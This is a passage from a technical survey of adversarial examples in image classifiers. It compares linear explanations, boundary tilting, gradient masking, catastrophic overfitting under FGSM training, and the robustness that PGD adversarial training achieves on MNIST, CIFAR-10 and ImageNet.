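The linear explanation can hold even if a network has many linear pieces, as long as they all have nearly the same gradient. Suppose 10,000 active units contribute equally to the gradient and an attack switches off 150 of them. The gradient then changes by about 1.5%, and FGSM remains nearly optimal. Many networks with random weights provably stay this close to linear.

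Sotoudeh and Thakur tested whether the pieces of the FGSM line have nearly the same gradient. They compared the gradient on each piece with the gradient at the original image, then averaged the differences, giving longer pieces more weight. Nearly equal gradients would have given an average close to zero, but it was more than 250%.

The 250% difference rules out a nearly constant gradient, but it doesn't show how badly FGSM performs, because only sign changes weaken FGSM. The difference would be the same if every entry kept its sign and became 3.5 times as large. If the percentage is relative to the length of the original gradient, the later gradients must on average be at least 1.5 times as long as the original, so growth in size explains part of the difference. Counting how many entries change sign would show how much of the rest affects FGSM.

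The attack results suggest that some gradient signs change. If they had all stayed the same, FGSM would have matched PGD on Lee and Chandrakasan's undefended networks, apart from rounding errors, but it was much less effective.

A weaker version of the linear explanation fits these results better. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a perturbation only needs a positive dot product with the gradient, provided that ε is large enough. FGSM can therefore succeed even if the gradient changes considerably along the step, as long as the combined changes to the features still raise the loss. This means one step can fool a network on many images even when the network is non-linear enough for PGD to find damaging changes on many others.

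In the same measurements, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary networks along the lines tested. This casts doubt on the idea that robust networks must be less linear. Like a linear model, a network that is nearly linear around an input can still resist attack there if its gradient is small relative to the margin. They could not tell whether having fewer pieces causes robustness, results from it or shares a common cause with it.

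### Do linear models fail in the same way?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, question whether linear models have the same weakness as deep networks. They first construct a problem where a linear model has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on these images ignores the noise and gives every pixel on the right about the same weight. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, a change of 0.5 per pixel, and a person would also see the result as halfway between the classes. Linearity is therefore not enough to make a model fragile, even in 10,000 dimensions.

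They also argue that adversarial examples for linear models on MNIST look quite different from those for deep networks on photographs. The perturbation that fools logistic regression on 3s and 7s is easy to see and roughly resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on a photograph of a panda was too small to see and resembled fine noise.

Image size does not explain this difference. Tanay and Griffin enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Making the model misclassify 99% of the test digits took a change of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

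The comparison with GoogLeNet is less convincing because both the model and the kind of image differ. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model and a maxout network on the same digits with the same ε, the linear model did slightly worse. Photographs may be easier to attack than digits, whatever the model. Fawzi and colleagues found that images of digits were on average twice as far from a linear classifier's boundary as photographs, relative to the length of the image vector.

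### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. We can picture this part as a thin sheet. A decision boundary may separate the classes well within the sheet and still run close to it elsewhere, so that a small step off the sheet crosses the boundary.

Linear models that fit the training data equally well can differ in their robustness to attack. Suppose one class lies at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), so the second feature never varies in the data. Models with the scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ give identical scores to every training input. The inputs are at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the first model's boundary, but only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the second model's, because an attacker can also change the second model's score through the second feature.

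Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between a model's weights and the line joining the two class averages. In the example, the angle is 0° for the first model and about 84° for the second. For any error-free linear model, the average ℓ2 distance to the boundary is half the distance between the class averages, multiplied by the cosine of this angle. Tilting the boundary along features that hardly vary in the data can therefore make the model more fragile while barely changing its ordinary accuracy.

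Their experiments with support vector machines support this account. Strong regularisation brought the weights close to the difference between the class averages and minimised the problem, while weak regularisation let the boundary tilt and produced strong adversarial examples. The account also fits the large differences in robustness that Galloway and colleagues found between linear models trained to tell 3s from 7s, although Tanay co-wrote that paper, so the support is not fully independent.

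By this account, how a model is trained matters more than whether it is linear or deep. But the mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers, so it does not show how much the boundaries of deep networks tilt.

### Accuracy lost to FGSM as a gauge of linearity

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) measures a network's linearity by how much accuracy FGSM removes, which may seem reasonable if linearity makes networks vulnerable to FGSM. The paper studies "unlearnable examples", which are training images altered, too slightly to notice, so that a network learns nothing useful from them. Liu and colleagues create the changes with a linear model and argue that networks trained on the altered images become more linear.

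They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of altered images and compared it with networks trained only on the remaining clean images:

| Training images | Accuracy without attack | FGSM, ε = 1/255 | FGSM, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% altered, 90% clean | 92.33% | 61.93% | 7.95% |
| The clean 90% only | 90.83% | 61.84% | 14.51% |
| 50% altered, 50% clean | 89.73% | 45.33% | 5.84% |
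| The clean 50% only | 87.69% | 59.69% | 13.60% |
| 90% altered, 10% clean | 74.81% | 19.60% | 2.61% |
| The clean 10% only | 68.78% | 48.56% | 6.34% |

FGSM at ε = 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44.4 points for the network trained with half its images altered, compared with 28.0 points for the network trained on the clean half alone. Networks trained on unlearnable examples made by seven other methods also lost more accuracy under FGSM. Liu and colleagues infer that such methods work by making networks more linear.

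This gauge does not distinguish a steep gradient from a constant one. Galloway and colleagues' models for classifying 3s and 7s were all exactly linear, but FGSM reduced their accuracy by very different amounts, so the gauge would rate some as much more linear than others.

Liu and colleagues' own measurements suggest that steepness is at least part of the explanation. They report that training on the altered images generally increases the singular values of the network's Jacobian, which collects the input gradients of all the outputs. Larger singular values mean that the outputs respond more strongly to small changes in the input, but they don't show that the response stays the same throughout the budget.

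The gauge also depends on accuracy before the attack. At ε = 8/255, the network trained on 90% altered images lost 72.2 points of accuracy and the one trained on 10% altered images lost 84.4, so the first would count as less linear by this gauge. The comparison with clean training reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's results conflict with using accuracy lost to FGSM as a gauge of linearity. Their robustly trained networks had fewer linear pieces, but such networks typically lose less accuracy to FGSM, so they would count as less linear by that gauge. The gauge would also make it true by definition that linear models suffer most, because any network that lost little accuracy would count as non-linear.

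A better test compares the actual drop in the margin after an FGSM step with ε‖g‖₁, the drop expected if the margin's gradient kept its value g from the original input. For a two-class linear model, the two are always equal, however large its weights. In a network, any difference between them shows that the gradient changed between the original input and the perturbed one.

### Superposition and perceptual manifolds

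Two recent explanations of adversarial examples make different predictions about depth and linearity. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Gorton and Lewis (2025), starts from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The network stores each feature as a direction in a layer's activations, and because these directions overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can activate many overlapping features a little, so that their effects on one target feature add up. The linear explanation also relies on small effects adding up, but here they add up inside the network. Gorton and Lewis expect the damage to compound from layer to layer, so greater depth should give an attacker more to exploit.

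Gorton and Lewis tested this on an 18-layer residual network with sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features. In the last group of layers, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 128 under FGSM and to 351 under PGD. This suggests that repeated steps exploit deep layers far better than a single step. However, the number of active features doesn't measure damage, and attacked images may activate more features simply because they are unlike the images used to train the autoencoder. They also acknowledge that they could not control superposition directly in this network, so they could not measure how much it contributes to the network's fragility.

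In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call its perceptual manifold. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 effective dimensions out of a possible 3,072, whereas real images of a class had about 10 by the same measure. They argue that such a large set comes close to almost every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, as the researchers had predicted.

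This account suggests that linear models should be fragile, though it makes no direct prediction about depth. Linear models should be fragile because a two-class linear model is confident about every input far enough to one side of a flat boundary, and that region has as many dimensions as the input space. Tanay and Griffin's half-black and half-white images are an exception. The linear model's confident regions are full-dimensional there too, but an attacker must change pixels by 0.5 to reach the boundary.

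## Apparent and real resistance in deep networks

A deep network may still classify an image correctly after FGSM or PGD because no perturbation within the budget would cause an error, or because the attack failed to find one by following the gradient. The second case is called gradient masking, and it has made many defended networks look robust when they were not. Adversarial training with PGD, by contrast, has produced networks that still resist much stronger attacks.

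### How a gradient becomes useless

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that designers can deliberately or accidentally mask a gradient by removing it, making it too small or adding noise to it.

A very small gradient can round to zero, as in Lee and Chandrakasan's six-layer network. This can also happen in logistic regression, which has no hidden layers.

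Suppose a logistic regression has ‖w‖₁ = 100 and gives an input a margin of 20. The minimum adversarial distance is then 0.2, and a signed step of 0.25 would lower the margin to −5. But in 32-bit arithmetic the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, so a program that computes the slope of the loss as that probability minus 1 gets exactly zero, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. If we divide w and b by ten, every input stays the same distance from the decision boundary, but FGSM succeeds.

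Some defences remove the gradient by using an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one entry, so the derivative is either zero or undefined. The encoding was designed to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples.

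In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran the encoded network as usual but replaced the encoding's steps with smooth ramps when computing derivatives, which gave them a usable gradient. Their attack reduced the network's accuracy to 1% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. The encoding had made the network less linear but not measurably more robust.

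Randomness adds noise to the gradient. One defence switches off a random selection of hidden units each time the network runs, so the gradient for one selection is a poor estimate of the gradient for the next. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random selections at every step, which reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

### Nine defences from one conference

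Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets that the papers themselves had set. The table gives some of the results:

| Defence and images | Why the gradient failed | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy after the repair |
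|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Steps with no derivative | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Steps with no derivative | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans each image first, CIFAR-10 | Gradient vanishes over a very long computation | 46% | 9% |

The network in the second row kept 30% accuracy because of its adversarial training, not its encoding. Networks with adversarial training alone did better on the same test.

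Eight of the nine papers proposed defences designed to stop gradient attacks, and one proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, so the count of seven in nine is not an estimate for deep networks in general. Even so, *Auto-ART* (2026) describes similar problems in later work. When researchers retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, they found that the original evaluations had often overstated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

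### Networks that learn to mislead FGSM

Masking can also develop during training, even in a network with no unusual components. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why training on FGSM examples encourages it. The training loss depends on the examples FGSM finds, and FGSM uses the network's gradient to find them. The network can therefore reach a low loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface near the training inputs so that FGSM finds only harmless changes.

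For example, one network with a single feature has a score of 1 at x = 0. The score rises with a slope of 2 within 0.05 of that point and falls with a slope of 1.2 everywhere else. An attack succeeds if it makes the score negative. With ε = 1, an attack could succeed by moving to x = 1, where the score is −0.04, but FGSM follows the local slope to x = −1, where the score is 2.04. PGD with small steps from x = 0 gets stuck near x = −0.05. If PGD starts from a uniformly random point instead, it succeeds slightly less than half the time.

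Tramèr and colleagues studied this effect in Inception v3, a deep network for ImageNet photographs. They compared an ordinary version with one trained on examples from a one-step attack similar to FGSM, which moves each image towards the class the network considers least likely. These are the error rates at ε = 16/256:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
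| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step computed on another network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The direct one-step attack raised the trained network's error rate by less than five points, but examples made for a different network raised it by 14 points. Taking a random step before computing the gradient raised it by 43 points, more than two gradient steps did. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the trained network's gradient at the original image was a worse direction for the attack than a random one.

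The gradient's average length was 0.17 in the trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one, so its direction, not a lack of size, weakened the one-step attack. On the ordinary network, that attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with only 7% on the trained network.

A two-class linear model cannot develop this apparent resistance to FGSM, because it has no curvature. Results on handwritten digits suggest that a nearly linear network is also less prone to it. After FGSM training, the loss from FGSM on two convolutional networks fell to 0% of the loss from an iterative attack, rounded to the nearest percent. On a fully connected network that Tramèr and colleagues describe as very close to linear, this percentage fell from 49% to 16%.

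### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a check for all five on a defended network:

| Sign of masking | Result for the defended network |
|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | Accuracy was 76.81% after one PGD step and 44.83% after 40 |
| Attacks that do not use the model's gradient do more damage than attacks that do | Accuracy was 70.13% on examples transferred from another network, compared with 44.83% under direct attack |
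| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | Accuracy fell to 0% |
| Random search finds damaging changes that PGD missed | 100,000 random points around each surviving image produced none |
| A larger budget does not help the attack | Accuracy fell from 44.83% at 8/255 to 8.12% at 64/255 |

The third sign, accuracy above zero under an attack with no limit on perturbation size, is the easiest to interpret. Such an attack can replace any image with a picture of something else, so any remaining accuracy must mean the attack failed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that a published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, kept some accuracy under PGD with no limit.

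A network can pass all five checks even though PGD misses some damaging changes. In the 2021 study, AutoAttack lowered the network's accuracy to 39.43%, about five points lower than 40 steps of PGD did. Comparing one step with 40 is also of little use if the single step was much smaller than ε. Random search is a weak test in high dimensions because random noise moves the score much less than a well-chosen change of the same size.

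The Inception network trained on one-step examples would pass the first check, since a two-step attack damaged its accuracy more than a one-step attack did. Only a comparison with transferred examples, or with an attack that begins with a random step, revealed how poorly its gradient guided the one-step attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* therefore adds another warning sign, a large gap between accuracy under a reasonable one-step attack and accuracy under stronger attacks. By that standard, many ordinary networks mask their gradients to some extent. For example, Lee and Chandrakasan's larger CIFAR-10 network kept some accuracy under FGSM but almost none under PGD.

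### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained on FGSM examples can suddenly lose their real robustness. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). The CIFAR-10 network they trained with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 correctly classified 85.18% of unaltered test images but none of the images attacked with PGD.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed an 18-layer residual network through the collapse. They measured local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. It is 1 if the gradient always points in the same direction and about 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. The collapse came at around the 23rd pass through the training data:

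| Measured on test images, ε = 8/255 | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so a single step was nearly as effective as many. Afterwards, an evaluator who used only FGSM would have thought the network's robust accuracy had doubled, although PGD fooled it on every image. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this to the network learning to mask its gradient.

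Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, so it does not require depth. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. On an ordinary image most of this filter's ReLU units were off, but slight random noise switched nearly half of them on and changed the gradient completely. Setting the filter's weights to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

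Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point within the budget could prevent the collapse. Training this way with a step of 10/255 gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD, but with a step of 16/255 the network collapsed again. They suggested that random starts help because the network is trained on more varied changes, including some that move features by less than ε.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested and rejected this explanation. They trained a network with PGD but pushed every change to a corner of the budget, where each feature moves by exactly ε. Its accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training, so training did not require the variety of changes that ordinary PGD produces.

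"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" argues that a random start helps because it reduces the average size of the perturbation, making the linear approximation behind FGSM more accurate. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.35% accuracy under attack, almost the same as the 45.60% with one. Both figures come from training stopped before any collapse.

Random starts raised the largest workable budget for FGSM training from 6/255 to 9/255, but training still collapsed at 10/255, where accuracy under PGD was 0%. Training on two-step PGD examples also collapsed at large budgets. However, collapse is not inevitable, since FGSM training on ImageNet did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

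Later methods have not fully removed the risk. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested N-FGSM, which adds noise before the gradient step, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At the largest of four budgets, N-FGSM training gave 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 4.13% for PGD training. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for measuring how well newer methods avoid the collapse.

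### The maxout network of 2014

These results cast doubt on an early success. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a mixture of ordinary digits and FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, and its error rate under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They did not test the network with an iterative attack.

One of their own results hints at masking. Examples made for the original, undefended maxout network gave the newly trained network an error rate of 19.6%, compared with 17.9% when it was attacked directly. A white-box attack should do at least as well as one computed on another model, as Tramèr and colleagues noted. The 1.7-point gap shows that the direct attack missed some damaging changes, but it doesn't show how many a better attack would have found.

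Tramèr and colleagues' own experiments on MNIST suggest that the number could be large. They trained several networks on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 and then measured these error rates:

| Network after FGSM training | FGSM | Most damaging transferred FGSM attack | Random step, then FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU units | 2.2% | 10.7% | 14.8% |
| Convolutional, tanh units | 3.7% | 29.3% | 17.1% |
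| Fully connected, four hidden layers | 25.5% | 32.1% | 47.5% |

One network did not show this pattern. It was trained with input dropout, which sets randomly chosen pixels to zero. Its error rate was 11.6% under FGSM and slightly lower under the other two attacks. The maxout network was also trained with dropout, which may have protected it if the dropout included the input pixels.

FGSM training can produce real robustness on digits. Wong and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on adversarial examples generated from a random start and checked the networks with an exact solver at ε = 0.1. Verified robust accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. The drop to 17.9% may therefore reflect a substantial improvement in the maxout network, but the results show only that its robust accuracy was at most 80.4%, because the transferred examples alone caused errors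 on 19.6% of the digits.

### Resistance that survives better attacks

The best-supported resistance comes from training on PGD examples. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness Mądry and colleagues had claimed for their CIFAR-10 network, which still classified 47% of images correctly at ε = 0.031. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues' solver gives stronger evidence. At ε = 0.1, their PGD-trained network was 97.66% accurate under PGD, less than one point above its verified robust accuracy.

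Networks for photographs are too large for such a check. These are Wong and colleagues' results from 2020, measured with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Network and images | Training | ε | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | Seven-step PGD | 8/255 | 82.46% | 50.69% |
| 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | FGSM with random start | 8/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
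| 50-layer residual network, ImageNet | FGSM with random start | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% |
| 50-layer residual network, ImageNet | "Free" adversarial training | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% |

"Free" adversarial training saves time by using each gradient computation to update both the attacked image and the network's weights.

The table gives typical results for standard networks, not the best reported. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noted in 2020 that only training with additional unlabelled images had improved on PGD training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended networks under AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard lists 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and records each model's design and whether it used extra training data.

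AutoAttack also shows that this resistance falls quickly as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applied it to an 18-layer residual network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack fell from 46.95% at the smallest of four budgets to 11.48% at the largest.

Training on ℓ∞ attacks lowers accuracy on unaltered images and gives little protection against other kinds of change. Athalye and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network was 95% accurate on unaltered images, about 12 points more than the PGD-trained network in the table, although part of this gap comes from the undefended network's larger design. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was more than 95% accurate on rotated digits, but only 65% accurate when Tramèr and colleagues rotated digits by 20° and then applied an iterative attack.

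### Why robust networks tend to be more linear

Networks that really resist these attacks tend to have a more constant gradient within the perturbation budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, the FGSM-trained network had a gradient alignment of 0.95 while it was still robust. At that point, its accuracy was 3.4 points higher under FGSM than under PGD, compared with about 22 points for Lee and Chandrakasan's undefended network.

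*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports similar behaviour in its adversarially trained networks. As the perturbation budget grows, the loss under FGSM rises almost linearly, while accuracy under seven-step PGD falls steadily to zero. The paper takes these results as signs that the networks do not mask their gradients. Both results also fit Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that robustly trained networks have fewer linear pieces.

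Under PGD training, a network has a harder time lowering its loss by curving the loss surface. Curvature near the image can make a single-step attack fail, but PGD computes a new gradient after each step and may still raise the loss. If it does, the network has to classify the attacked images correctly to keep the loss low. Masking is still possible, because a network could learn to make a weak version of PGD fail, as the collapse under two-step training shows.

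Encouraging linearity directly also improves robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined FGSM training with a penalty that grows as gradient alignment falls. The penalty prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255 and brought results close to those of ten-step PGD training. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found that adding noise to the training images also prevents the collapse, and attributes this to better local linearity.

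As in a linear model, a nearly constant gradient protects a network only if it is also small compared with the margin.

Durgule's experiment leaves open whether a network can be robust without much local linearity. It measured the gradient along the attack's path, while gradient alignment uses random points, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Cosine similarity also does not measure the gradient's length or how many of its signs change.

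The networks with the best-supported resistance to FGSM and PGD behave more like linear models around each input, although the gradient can still differ from one input to another. Strong non-linearity near an input often produces resistance that disappears under a better attack. These findings undermine the usual argument that networks resist FGSM and PGD because they are non-linear.

### What a linear model gains from the same training

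A two-class linear model avoids the main problem with FGSM training, because FGSM always finds its exact worst case.

The model has much less room to improve, however, because it must use the same weights for every input. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a model already fits its training data poorly, adversarial training only makes the fit worse.

In Fawzi and colleagues' 2 × 2 images of vertical and horizontal lines, the lines are brighter than the background by 1, but the class averages differ by only 0.1 in each pixel. So no linear model, however it is trained, can classify every image correctly under attack once ε reaches 0.05.

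A network can use the direction of the line instead. Every vertical image differs from every horizontal one by 1.1 in at least one pixel, so a network that assigns each input the class of its nearest training image in the ℓ∞ norm resists any change smaller than 0.55. ReLU units can compute these distances exactly, so adversarial training could increase the network's robustness to 11 times the linear limit if it reached this solution.

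Results on real digits also suggest that networks can gain more than linear models. The most robust of Galloway and colleagues' linear models for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 25% at ε = 0.25. Wong and colleagues' PGD-trained network had an error rate of 10.1% under PGD, even though it faced a larger budget of ε = 0.3 and had to distinguish all ten digits. The linear figure is exact, but the network's true error rate may be higher, because the solver could not check it at that budget.

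Much of this advantage on MNIST may not depend on depth. Tramèr and colleagues found that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes most changes of up to 0.3. An ordinary convolutional network with this rounding step misclassified at most 11.4% of the digits under an iterative attack.

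Rounding blocks the gradient, so a failed attack alone would be weak evidence of real resistance. There is still reason to expect some, because an attacker can change the rounded value of only about 47 of the 784 pixels in an average image. Rounding would also limit an attack on a linear model that took the rounded pixels as input, although the combined model would no longer be linear. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no similarly simple way to clean up ImageNet photographs.
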